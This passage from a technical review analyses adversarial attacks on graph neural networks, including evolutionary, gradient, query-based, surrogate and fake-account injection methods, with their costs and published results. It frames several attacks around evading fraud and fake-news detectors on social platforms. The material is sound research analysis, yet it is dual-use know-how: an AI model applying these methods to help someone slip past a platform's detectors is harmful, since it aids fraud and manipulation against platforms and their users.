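An attacker who can change only a few links therefore gains little by switching to EvA, probably because PR-BCD already causes almost one error per flip at small budgets, which leaves little room for improvement. The budget is a share of the links that touch attacked nodes. The Cora-ML test set has 281 papers, so if these have a typical number of links, a 1% budget is about 15 flips. With that budget, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify about 13 more papers, and EvA about 18. With a 5% budget, or about 76 flips, PR-BCD caused about 41 errors and EvA about 79. EvA can cause more than one error per flip because a single link between two attacked papers can make the model misclassify both.

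EvA's lead is less consistent in other tests. On a network of computer products sold on Amazon, it shrank from 4.3 points with a 1% budget to 1.9 points with a 10% budget. When the GCN had access to the whole Cora-ML graph during training, EvA was ahead with small budgets, but with a 20% budget PR-BCD lowered accuracy to 56.1% and EvA only to 57.4%.

The comparison also changes when no node may gain more than half its original number of links. This limit matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because an account that suddenly doubles its friends looks suspicious. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared a version of EvA that respects the limit with LR-BCD, a similar adaptation of PR-BCD by Gosch and others. On PubMed, EvA was ahead with budgets up to 5%, but with a 20% budget LR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 54.1% and EvA lowered it only to 60.5%. This contradicts their statement that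 EvA was consistently better. EvA probably fell behind because many flips on PubMed break the limit and it replaces them with random ones, which disrupts the search.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues repeat the figure of about 11 points in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. All these comparisons come from the team that designed EvA, so an independent replication would be valuable, particularly one that tunes PR-BCD as carefully as EvA.

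### What the search costs

The lists take little memory. A budget of 5% of PubMed's 44,338 links is about 2,200 flips. At 8 bytes per flip, one candidate takes 18 kB and a population of 1,024 takes 18 MB. The budget in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments is smaller because it counts only links that touch attacked nodes. If the attacked nodes are a random tenth of all nodes, a 5% budget is about 420 flips, and the whole population takes 3.4 MB. A table with one byte for each of PubMed's 194 million node pairs would take 194 MB per candidate and 199 GB for the population.

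Evaluating the candidates takes much more memory. EvA runs the model on many altered graphs at once by stacking them into one large graph, with no links between them. A stack of 1,024 PubMed graphs has 20 million nodes. The GCN in these experiments computes 64 numbers per node in its hidden layer, and storing them at 4 bytes each takes 5.2 GB. Copying each paper's 500 features for every candidate would add another 40 GB. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used an Nvidia H100, a large data-centre GPU, and still had to evaluate fewer than 1,024 candidates at a time on PubMed.

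The 2025 preprint describes EvA's memory as linear in the budget. That is true of storing the candidates, but the memory for the stacked graphs also grows with the number of nodes and links. The 2026 abstract claims only that sparse storage greatly reduces memory. An attacker with a small GPU can run the candidates in smaller groups, which takes longer but gives the same result. EvA also needs no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

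EvA uses most of its compute on repeated model runs. With its usual settings, it evaluates 1,024 × 500 = 512,000 altered graphs. PR-BCD runs for 500 epochs plus 100 of fine-tuning, each with a forward and a backward pass, so EvA evaluates about 850 altered graphs for each PR-BCD epoch.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because each PR-BCD epoch runs the GNN with a block of candidate pairs as extra links. With the 500,000 pairs that Akhondzadeh and colleagues used, a PR-BCD pass on PubMed processes about 12 times as many links as one EvA evaluation. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, EvA processes about 23 times as many links as PR-BCD in total. On Cora-ML, where the block is larger relative to the graph, EvA processes between four and five times as many. These estimates leave out the work on node features, which would raise both ratios because EvA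 runs the model far more often.

With smaller populations or fewer generations, EvA runs faster but finds weaker attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues varied these settings on PubMed and measured time, memory and the resulting accuracy. EvA and PR-BCD did about equally well with less than a minute of computing time. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD hardly changed. Increasing PR-BCD's block from 500 pairs to 4 million, or running it for more epochs, made no noticeable difference. Increasing EvA's population helped more than running it for more generations.

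On PubMed, EvA is better than PR-BCD for attackers who can use more computation on a single attack, and for researchers who want to know how badly a model can fail. It isn't clearly better for attackers who are short on time.

### Dividing a large graph

EvA's search becomes much less effective on arXiv, which has almost nine times as many nodes as PubMed. With a 10% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 70.5% to 63.5%. With a 1% budget, it lowered accuracy to 66.9%, slightly worse than PR-BCD's 66.3%.

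One probable reason is that a candidate on arXiv contains thousands of flips but receives a single score, so a candidate with a few excellent flips can lose a tournament because its other flips are bad. The number of possible candidates also grows extremely fast with the budget.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore divide the attacked nodes into groups. EvA attacks the first group, keeps the changes, and then attacks the next group on the altered graph. Each group gets a budget based on the number of links that touch it. If there were only 1,000 possible flips, a single search for four of them would have a search space of 1,000⁴, or a trillion, ordered lists. Splitting it into two searches for two flips each would reduce that to a million lists per search. But as with SAG's slices, the attack can't move flips between groups, and it may miss sets of flips that only work together across groups.

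On arXiv, this exchange was clearly worthwhile:

| Attack | 1% budget | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm, with sparse storage | 69.8% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| EvA | 66.9% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| EvA, divided | 61.1% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues put the improvement at about 8 points or more, but it is 5.8 points with a 1% budget and 16 with a 10% budget. Their formula for the group budgets, taken literally, counts each link between two groups twice, so the divided attack may have been allowed somewhat more flips. Dividing the nodes did not help on Cora-ML.

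Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD much stronger on arXiv, though not as strong as EvA. Undivided PR-BCD was weaker than both divided attacks, even with the largest block that fitted on the GPU, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues put at 10 million pairs. This limit seems inconsistent with Geisler and colleagues' measurement of 4.29 GB for a block of that size on the same graph, since an H100 usually has 80 GB.

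Another reason for caution is how much the outcome depends on the setup. Geisler and colleagues' own PR-BCD attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on arXiv to 23.5%, far below anything in the table. But they allowed changes to 10% of all links, not just 10% of those that touch attacked papers, and they trained the model differently, so the two results don't show which attack is stronger.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a test closer to fraud on a social network. The attacker controlled 1,000 random arXiv nodes, like a set of purchased accounts, and targeted 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy on the targets to 59.3%, compared with 64.9% for PR-BCD. With a 5% budget, the two attacks' results differed by less than a percentage point.

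The divided attack on arXiv used 98 groups of up to 500 nodes and ran 300 generations of 45 candidates for each group, a total of 1.3 million evaluations on a graph with more than a million links. If the groups stay the same size as the graph grows, the number of groups grows in proportion to n. Each evaluation covers the whole graph and takes time proportional to the number of links, so the total runtime grows with n² when the average number of links per node is constant.

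The quadratic growth therefore reappears in the runtime. An attack on every node of Products would take 65 million evaluations across 4,800 groups, or about two years at one per second. An attacker could save time by running the model only on each group's receptive field, but this would help less on a well-connected graph.

### Do gradients explain the difference?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the gap arises because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes instead of whole flips and don't capture how flips affect each other.

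Such interactions can mislead a gradient attack even in the simple example with two rounds of averaging, where account A ends with a score of 0.82 and the attacker wants to lower it. If A befriends G, who scores 0.9 and has no other friends, A's score rises to 0.84. Linking G to H, who scores 0, doesn't affect A unless A and G are friends. But the two links together lower A's score to 0.77. At the start, the derivative for the first link has the wrong sign and the derivative for the second is zero, so a gradient attack would rank neither as useful. EvA scores each list of changes as a whole, so it would pick up the benefit if both links happened to be in the same candidate.

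When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled pairs of possible flips in Cora-ML, they found several misleading gradients and several such interactions for each node. These errors are therefore easy to find, but the experiment did not measure how much they weaken a gradient attack.

Attacks on single nodes provide better evidence. PR-BCD did better than EvA with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to 10 flips on Cora-ML, EvA failed on 2 nodes, compared with 16 for PR-BCD. Both attacks used the tanh margin, so the loss doesn't explain the difference. The pattern suggests that interactions between flips matter more than the error in the derivative for a single flip, because that error would also hurt PR-BCD when it can make only one flip. PR-BCD can correct some of these errors, though, because it tests whole flips before choosing its final answer.

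For global attacks, EvA worked slightly better with accuracy as its score than with the tanh margin, and both worked better than cross-entropy. Since PR-BCD also uses the tanh margin, Akhondzadeh and colleagues conclude that the loss can't be the only reason for the gap. They suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in a local optimum, a set of flips that no small adjustment improves. This would explain why larger blocks and more epochs didn't help it on PubMed.

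The nodes that each attack targeted are consistent with this. On average over 10 runs with a 10% budget, both attacks mostly added links to nodes that had few. But EvA used more of its budget on well-connected nodes and on nodes that the model classified confidently. Those nodes are hard for PR-BCD to attack because the tanh margin is almost flat for them, so the first of several necessary flips has a tiny derivative. EvA can keep a group of flips that together change the prediction, although accuracy doesn't reflect partial progress either.

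EvA also has an advantage unrelated to gradients, because it considers only pairs that include an attacked node, while PR-BCD samples from all pairs. When a tenth of the nodes are under attack, only 19% of pairs meet this condition. The restriction is not the main reason for EvA's lead on Cora-ML, since the version without targeted mutation still lowered accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 58.5% for PR-BCD. The restriction could matter more on arXiv, where dividing the nodes helped both attacks.

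Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention combining gradient and evolutionary search as future work. For example, an attacker could run PR-BCD first and include its best flips in EvA's starting population, so the search would not have to begin with random lists. Like EvA itself, this would require running the model many times on altered copies of the graph, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for some attackers.

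## What does an attacker pay who can only query the model?

EvA tests about half a million altered graphs in a single attack, which is practical only for someone who has a copy of the model. An attacker without a copy must send the platform a query for each prediction, and the platform can count, delay or refuse these queries. The attacker's memory and computing time matter much less, because the platform runs the model.

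Queries can also cost money, because machine-learning services often charge for each one (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*). Sending many queries raises the attacker's risk of detection (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*).

Papers on these attacks usually assume the attacker can submit any altered graph and read the prediction. A social platform is unlikely to offer this. Account A's operator would have to send a friend request, wait for the other person to accept it, and then see whether the platform still flags A. One query can take several real changes to the graph. The budget Δ covers only the changes that remain at the end, so it leaves out any that are later undone. Published query counts probably understate the work needed on a real platform.

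### Learning which links to cut

RL-S2V, the main method in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, uses reinforcement learning to choose which links to flip. In each attempt, it flips a fixed number of links one at a time and then queries the model. The reward is +1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right, so the method needs only the predicted label. Over many attempts, it learns a function Q that estimates the final reward for each possible flip.

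Scoring all n² pairs at every step would take too long, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of a link separately. One function scores each node u as the first end, on the assumption that the program will then pick the best second end v:

$$Q_1(s, u) = \max_v Q_2(s, u, v)$$

With 20,000 accounts, the program computes 40,000 scores per flip instead of 400 million. A small GNN produces the scores from each node's features and surroundings, so the same scoring function works for different targets.

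The largest test used one day of transactions from an e-commerce company, a graph with 2.38 million nodes and 8.1 million links between buyers, sellers and credit cards. A GCN classified transactions as normal or abnormal, and the attacker could delete one link within two steps of the target. RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 88.67% to 85.43%, while a random deletion lowered it to 87.44% and trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 85.22%. A single deletion could change the correct prediction for only about 28 of the 812 targets, and RL-S2V found about 26 of them.

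The size of the graph made little difference to this search. The average node has 6.8 links, so a typical target has roughly 50 links within two steps, which an attacker could test with 50 queries. A target near a busy seller has many more links.

Training RL-S2V can take far more queries. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* doesn't give a query count, but *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) trained RL-S2V for 100,000 steps for each dataset and budget, using a surrogate model. If each step took one query to a real platform, one training run would take 100,000 queries, enough to test every permitted deletion for 2,000 typical targets.

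RL-S2V makes more sense for an attacker who can reuse what it has learned. In the original experiments, the researchers trained it on one set of targets and then attacked new ones without further queries. The table gives the fall in accuracy as a share of the fall from the best possible deletion:

| Graph | RL-S2V, with queries | RL-S2V, new targets without queries | Random deletion, new targets |
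|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 98% | 66% | 46% |
| Cora | 95% | 55% | 19% |
| PubMed | 88% | 68% | 15% |
| Transactions | 94% | 93% | 38% |

Someone with thousands of accounts to disguise might therefore find the training worthwhile. But these tests allowed only deletions, which would not help account A.

### Estimating a gradient from the answers

If the platform returns probabilities instead of just a label, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The simplest way is a finite difference, in which the attacker adds or removes one edge, queries the model and compares the new loss with the original.

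$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} \approx \mathcal{L}(A \text{ with link } ij \text{ added}) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Each query gives information about one pair of nodes, so estimating the gradient for a whole graph of n nodes takes about n²/2 queries. A more accurate estimate measures the loss on both sides of each pair's current value, which takes two queries per pair, or about n² in total. On PubMed, the less accurate estimate takes 194 million queries. At ten queries per second, an attacker would need more than seven months to estimate a single gradient.

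To attack one account, the attacker needs to estimate the gradient for only n − 1 pairs, or 19,716 on PubMed. The attacker can reduce the number of queries further by changing many entries at once in a random direction. Let N be the number of pairs considered, g the true gradient and u a random vector with N entries and length 1. The attacker can get g · u from the change in the loss along u, and N(g · u)u equals g on average.

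A single estimate of this kind is very rough, because one number can't describe N derivatives. If the loss is nearly linear, averaging over Q random directions gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2} = \frac{N-1}{Q}$$

where ĝ is the estimate. With 50 directions and 19,716 pairs, the squared error is almost 400 times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing it to the size of the gradient itself takes about N directions, by which point the attacker could have tested every pair separately. Sampling directions saves queries only if a rough estimate is good enough.

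*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses one random direction per round. It treats the attack as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays. Each possible set of flips is a machine, and the model's answer is the payout.

The attack keeps a number for each link that the target could gain or lose. In each round, it adds a small random vector to these numbers, adds or removes the links with the highest totals and queries the model. It has to change whole links because an ordinary platform has no fractional friendships. The attack then uses the answer to estimate a gradient, takes a step and projects the result back within the budget, as PGD does.

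Wang and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified nodes on each of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with 50 queries and up to five flips per target by default. They report success rates above 80%, sometimes above 90%, while RL-S2V reached at most 80%. RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to reach a similar success rate.

These query counts are low, but nodes on these graphs have so few links that five new ones can outnumber the originals. The attacker could also link the target to any other node.

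The gradient estimate probably does not explain the attack's success. If the published settings for Cora are taken literally, a typical number moves by about 2,600 in one step when the margin is 0.5, but the projection caps every number at 0.3. Each round would then erase the information gained in earlier rounds and try an almost unrelated set of five flips. The released code may behave differently. Comparing the attack with 50 random sets of five flips would be a useful check.

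Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the attack's regret, the total gap between the losses it obtains over T queries and those from the best set of flips. The bound is proportional to √N·T^(3/4), so the bound on the average gap per query is proportional to √N/T^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, this average is about 20 for Cora with 50 queries, although the loss is a difference between two probabilities and can range only from −1 to 1. It falls below 1 only after N² queries, or more than 7 million. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which GNNs generally don't have. The bound therefore gives no assurance about an attack with 50 queries.

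### When the platform returns only a label

Suppose account A's operator could see its average score. Adding one friend with a score of 0 would lower it from 0.80 to 0.60, so the operator would know that this friend helps. If the platform shows only whether it flags A, the operator sees "flagged" both before and after. The same happens with any one friend alone, so testing them one by one doesn't reveal which ones help.

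The operator can instead start with a large change that works, such as ten new friends, and then look for a smaller one. Mu and colleagues use this idea against models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. Their attack works as follows:

1. Group the nodes into clusters. Flip random pairs within clusters, then between clusters, then anywhere, until the label changes.
2. Treat these flips as a direction away from the original graph, and find the point along it where the label changes by repeatedly halving the distance.
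3. Tilt the direction slightly at random. Find the point on the new direction that has the same cost in flips as the old boundary point, and query it. If the label is already wrong there, the new direction is cheaper.
4. Combine the answers from 100 random tilts, move in the direction they favour, and repeat from step 3.

Step 3 needs only one query because it determines which direction requires a smaller change to the graph, not how much smaller. Without this shortcut, the attack would have to search for the boundary again after every tilt. The table shows the results against GIN, a GNN. The number of possible links is for a graph of average size.

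| Dataset | Average nodes | Possible links | Queries | Queries without shortcut | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL (images) | 21.5 | 221 | 1,622 | 9,859 | 92% |
| IMDB (social networks) | 19.8 | 186 | 1,800 | 12,943 | 82% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 29.9 | 431 | 1,822 | 10,305 | 89% |

Even with the shortcut, the attack used roughly four to ten queries for every possible link, while a finite-difference estimate from probabilities would take about one. Hiding the probabilities therefore means an attacker needs more queries, but it doesn't prevent an attack on graphs this small.

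The successful attacks flipped 4 to 16 node pairs on average, which is a large change to a small graph. The paper's formula sets the budget at 20% of all pairs, or more than 80 flips for a typical NCI1 molecule with 32 links.

Mu and colleagues didn't test a large network. If attacking a single PubMed paper also took four to ten queries per possible link, the attacker would need about 80,000 to 200,000 queries. This is only a guess, because the attacker chooses the number of rounds and might accept a less efficient set of flips.

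### Choosing accounts without any queries

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker who sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions. The attacker chooses a few nodes and alters their features. Many GNNs average over neighbours, so the attacker can roughly estimate from the links alone which nodes affect the most predictions.

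The method uses a random walk that moves to one of a node's neighbours, or stays put, with equal probability. If M holds these probabilities, a node's importance is the total probability that walks from all nodes end there after L steps:

$$I_i = \sum_j \left[M^L\right]_{ji}$$

In the earlier example, A has two friends, B and C, who have no other links. After one step, a walk from A ends at A with probability 1/3, and walks from B and C end there with probability 1/2 each. A's importance is the sum of these probabilities, 1.33, compared with 0.83 each for B and C. The averaging detector uses the same probabilities as weights, so changing A's profile has the largest total effect on the three scores.

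Computing the importance of every node takes L passes over the links. For the Facebook network of 2011, four passes would take about 550 billion additions, while one full gradient has 2.6 × 10^17 entries.

Choosing the nodes with the highest importance increased the model's loss but not its error rate, because nearby nodes often affected the same predictions. Ma and colleagues therefore choose one node at a time. After each choice, they exclude the node's neighbours and give less weight to the predictions that the node probably already changes. This version takes more computation because it needs a list of the nodes that most influence each prediction.

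The attack changed the features of 1% of the nodes, leaving out the 10% with the most links because an attacker is unlikely to control celebrity accounts. On PubMed, it lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 85.7% to 77.3%, while changing random nodes lowered it to 82.0%. On Cora, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 78.5%, but choosing the permitted nodes with the most links lowered it slightly further, to 78.2%. The attack had a much larger effect on a seven-layer model called JK-Net, whose accuracy on Cora fell from 86.2% to 52.7%, compared with 68.8% for random nodes. The extra layers probably help the attacker because they spread each change further.

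The attacks in these experiments still relied partly on access to the model. Ma and colleagues chose the nodes using only the graph's links, but they decided which features to change, and in which direction, by averaging gradients from the attacked model over all nodes. The gradients stood in for expert knowledge, such as a fraudster's sense of what makes a profile look genuine.

Later work has refined that choice. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) connects it to the problem of finding the people who would spread a message furthest. *GAIM* (2024) adds a surrogate model and uses linear programming to make the optimisation more efficient.

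### When is a surrogate cheaper than querying?

Once an attacker has trained a surrogate, they can test as many flips as they like on it without contacting the platform, but some flips that work on the surrogate will fail on the real model.

How much these errors reduce the attack's success depends on the budget. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, SGA's success rate against a GCN on arXiv was 34 percentage points below that of PR-BCD, which attacks the model directly. With a budget equal to all the links, the gap was 2 points. If an attacker could close these gaps with 50 queries per target, each additional success would take about 147 queries with the smaller budget and 2,500 with the larger one. Queries are therefore more valuable when the attacker can make few changes, since a surrogate is good enough when the budget is large. Real query attacks would probably gain less,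 because the attacker sees only the model's answers.

Training a surrogate also requires labels, which an attacker may not have, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* notes. The attack in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses estimated labels, called pseudo-labels, instead and sends no queries. Missing links can be less of a problem than missing labels. Zügner and colleagues found that a direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, while an attack through other nodes needed 75%.

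The attacker can also reduce errors without queries by using more of their own computing time. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) samples the surrogate's gradient at several points between "no link" and "link", which better reflects the effect of fully adding or removing the link. This can't correct for differences between the surrogate and the platform's model.

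Wan and colleagues combine the two approaches in GRABNEL, an attack that also targets whole-graph classifiers. It fits a simple statistical model to the answers it has received, then uses that model to choose the next altered graph to submit. On COLLAB, a standard set of graphs, GRABNEL lowered a GCN's accuracy from 79.7% to 35.4%, compared with 58.6% for the 2018 genetic algorithm and 36.7% for a gradient attack with full access to the GCN. In a test on Twitter discussions, GRABNEL made a fake-news detector about a third less effective by adding new accounts.

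GRABNEL's query limit still grows quadratically with the number of nodes, n. In the main experiments, the attacker could flip up to 0.03n² node pairs and send 40 queries per permitted flip, or 1.2n² queries in total. Wan and colleagues capped the total at 20,000, which a graph of about 130 nodes already reaches. The growth is quadratic because the number of permitted flips grows with n², so an attacker with a fixed number of flips would avoid it.

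Recent papers disagree about whether to use queries. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that surrogate models often fail because their structure and built-in assumptions differ from those of the real model. Its attack queries the real model and adds new nodes. The attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) returns to reinforcement learning and chooses the new nodes' features and links together.

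*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a surrogate model and no queries, even though the attacker sees only the attacked nodes' direct links, true labels and features. The attack targets graphs with several types of nodes and links, and the paper reports competitive success rates against five kinds of model. This makes it hard for a platform to rely on query limits alone, because they don't affect an attacker who sends no queries.

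## How does the cost change when the attacker adds fake accounts?

Most of the attacks so far change links between existing accounts, most of which belong to other people. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, point out that an attacker usually can't control the existing users of a site like Twitter or Weibo, but can register new accounts that follow people or comment on the same posts. In this approach, called node injection, the attacker adds r new nodes, chooses their features and links, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

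In the earlier example, account A's operator needed two well-established accounts to accept a friend request. The operator could instead open two new accounts with profiles that score 0 and make both friends with A. A's average falls from 0.80 to 0.48, as before, without anyone else having to agree.

An attacker still needs other people's cooperation to link fake accounts to theirs. Wang and colleagues note that some Facebook users don't allow friend requests from strangers with whom they share no friends. When the researchers barred the new nodes from linking directly to the target, the attack still worked but was much less successful.

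### Fewer links to consider, but also features

If an attacker adds r accounts to a network of n, each new account can link to any existing account and to the other new ones, so there are r·n + r(r − 1)/2 possible new links. For 100 new accounts on a network of one million, that is 100 million links to existing accounts and 4,950 among the new ones. The existing accounts form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, 5,000 times as many. At 4 bytes per entry, storing the possible new links takes 0.4 GB, while the network's dense adjacency matrix takes 4 TB.

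This reduction depends on r staying small. If the attacker adds accounts in proportion to the size of the network, such as 1% of n, the number of candidates is about n²/100, which again grows with the square of n.

The attacker also has to choose features for the new accounts. With 100 accounts and 500 features each, the attacker has to choose 50,000 values, far fewer than the 100 million possible links.

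Being able to choose the fake accounts' features makes the attack more powerful. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang et al., 2022) proves that against an undefended linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing nodes with the same budget. Instead of linking an existing node u to another node v, the attacker can add a new node linked to both and give it features that have the same effect on u. Changing those features further can increase the damage.

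However, the budget counts new nodes for the attacker who injects them and individual changes for the other attacker. A new node with several links therefore uses no more of the budget than one flipped link, which favours injection.

### AFGSM: a formula for the best links

Wang and colleagues first adapted older attacks to node injection. The adapted standard gradient attack scaled no better than the original, because it still computed derivatives for the full matrix. On a machine with 128 GB of memory, it could not handle graphs with more than 30,000 nodes.

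Their own attack, the Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method (AFGSM), uses the same linear two-layer surrogate as Nettack. It adds one node w at a time, with a preset number of links, and assumes that this doesn't change the link counts of existing nodes. The target u's class scores then become approximately

$$z_u' \approx z_u + a_u \sum_j a_j h_j + \Big(\sum_j a_j \hat A_{ju} + \frac{a_u}{\tilde d_w}\Big) h_w$$

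Here h_j is the list of class scores computed from node j's features alone, and d̃ is a node's number of links plus one. The weight a_j is 1/√(d̃_w d̃_j) if w links to j, and 0 otherwise. The first added term is the effect of w's other friends, which become friends of friends of u. The second is the effect of w's own features, which reach u directly and through mutual friends.

Once the attacker has decided whether w links to u, the formula is linear in the other links and also linear in the features. AFGSM finds the most useful features, whose weights favour a wrong class over the right one, once for all the new nodes. To choose the links, it scores each existing node and takes the best ones.

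The runtime is proportional to r·(n + f·F), where F is the number of possible features and f is the number of features each node has. Adding 10 nodes to PubMed requires computing about 200,000 link scores. Choosing 20 links greedily with the dense matrix would require computing 7.8 billion derivatives.

Wang and colleagues ignore changes in link counts because the graph is large, but the error depends on how many links each affected node has. If we again subtract 0.5 from every profile score, account A's average is 0.30. Adding a friend with a profile score of 0, which becomes −0.5, lowers the average to 0.10, but the approximation gives 0.13 because it still divides by three instead of four. AFGSM updates the graph after each new node, so these errors don't build up.

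The researchers attacked 50 nodes on each graph, one at a time, with 10 new nodes and 20 links per target. They then retrained a GCN on the altered graph. These are its accuracies on the targets (DBLP is a citation network of 16,766 papers):

| Graph | No attack | Random new nodes | Nettack | Dense gradient | AFGSM | AFGSM, surrogate retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 89.2% | 77.2% | 24.8% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
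| Cora | 92.8% | 86.8% | 32.4% | 25.6% | 30.4% | 21.2% |
| DBLP | 88.0% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| PubMed | 90.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

AFGSM did slightly less damage than the dense gradient on three graphs and slightly more on DBLP. With 50 targets, a four-point gap is only two nodes. Retraining the surrogate after each new node made AFGSM stronger but took more computation. On Cora, Metattack did the most damage, reducing the GCN to 18.8% accuracy, but in runtime tests on parts of DBLP it took up to 3,000 times as long as AFGSM.

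The largest test used 149,177 Reddit posts with 5.2 million links. AFGSM lowered the GCN's accuracy from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random new nodes had no effect. SGA, which adds links between existing posts, had lowered a GCN's accuracy on the full Reddit graph to 5.4%. The gap is probably partly because AFGSM could choose only the new nodes' links in this test, not their features. AFGSM could also add only half as many nodes as the target had links, so the target's number of neighbours could grow by at most half, while SGA could double it.

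Wang and colleagues report that on very large graphs, training the model becomes the bottleneck, not the attack.

### TDGIA: start with the nodes that have few links

An attacker with many targets also has to decide which of them to link to. The KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, set this problem on a citation network of 659,574 papers with 2.9 million links. Teams could add up to 500 fake papers, with up to 100 links each, to attack 50,000 target papers.

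There are 25 million possible links between the fake papers and the targets. The attack that Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, developed after the contest avoids scoring them by giving one score to each target:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v \, k}} + \frac{0.1}{d_v}$$

Here d_v is the target's number of links and k is the maximum number per fake node. With k = 100, a paper with one link scores 0.19 and a paper with 100 links scores 0.01. The attack works as follows:

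1. Train a surrogate GCN and calculate λ for each target. Multiply it by a factor between 0.67 and 1 that is higher when the surrogate still favours its original prediction.
2. Add a fifth of the fake nodes and link them to the targets with the highest scores.
3. Adjust the fake nodes' features for 2,000 gradient steps to make the surrogate's original predictions less likely. The loss ignores a target once that probability is below 1.8%, so the attack doesn't waste effort on it.
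4. Recalculate the scores and add the next fifth.

Each gradient step of the attack takes about as long as a training step, so the runtime grows with the number of links in the graph. Zou and colleagues say the attack usually takes less time than training the surrogate. With their published settings, the attack and the training each take 10,000 steps.

They tested TDGIA against the 12 best defences from the contest, and against seven GNNs on Reddit and arXiv. The accuracies below are weighted averages in which the most robust models count most:

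| Graph | Nodes | Targets | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup | 659,574 | 50,000 | 68.6% | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 55,334 | 95.6% | 93.6% | 88.1% |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 48,603 | 71.3% | 67.0% | 58.5% |

TDGIA lowered the KDD Cup average by more than twice as much as the best contest entry, which lowered it to 64.9%. TDGIA used at most 88 links per fake paper, because many of the defences removed papers with close to 100 links. It therefore added at most 44,000 links in total, fewer than one per target. An undefended GCN was much easier to attack, and most of the top attacks cut its accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%.

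The choice of surrogate also mattered. With a GCN as the surrogate, TDGIA lowered the KDD Cup average by 8.1 points. With six other surrogates, the drop was 4.9 to 6.8 points, still larger than any contest entry achieved.

### Runtimes on large graphs

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested injection attacks on the same citation network under different rules. As in the EvA experiments, the model did not see the test papers during training, so it could not memorise them. The team includes several of TDGIA's designers.

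The attacker could add 1,500 nodes, with up to 100 links each on the citation network and 200 on Reddit. The table gives runtimes on a 32 GB GPU. It also gives average accuracy on the citation network for ten models, most of which have some defence. FGSM is a gradient attack on the features, and Zou and colleagues' version links the fake nodes to targets at random.

| Attack | Accuracy, citation network | Time, citation network | Time, Reddit |
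|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | – | – |
| Random | 65.8% | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |
| FGSM | 65.9% | 16 minutes | 19 minutes |
| TDGIA | 60.8% | 68 minutes | 115 minutes |

Both gradient attacks finished sooner on the citation network than on Reddit, even though the citation network has 2.8 times as many nodes and the settings allowed more iterations on it (5,000 compared with 2,000). It has only a quarter as many links as Reddit. If runtime grew with the square of the number of nodes, the attacks would have taken about eight times as long on the citation network.

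FGSM did no more damage than random fake nodes, despite taking more than 70 times as long. The attacker's choice of which nodes to link to therefore seems to matter a lot. Zou and colleagues found the same on the KDD Cup graph, where TDGIA's method of choosing targets almost doubled the damage.

TDGIA did most of its damage to papers with few links. In a group of test papers with an average of two links, it lowered the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 59.9% to 42.4%. In a group with an average of 13 links, accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 75.0%.

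Training the GAT on graphs with fake papers almost eliminated the damage. The attack then lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 67.9% to 67.7%, compared with 68.0% to 56.6% without this training. But the attacker planned the attack on an ordinary GCN and did not adapt it to this defence.

### GraphTextack: fake accounts with text

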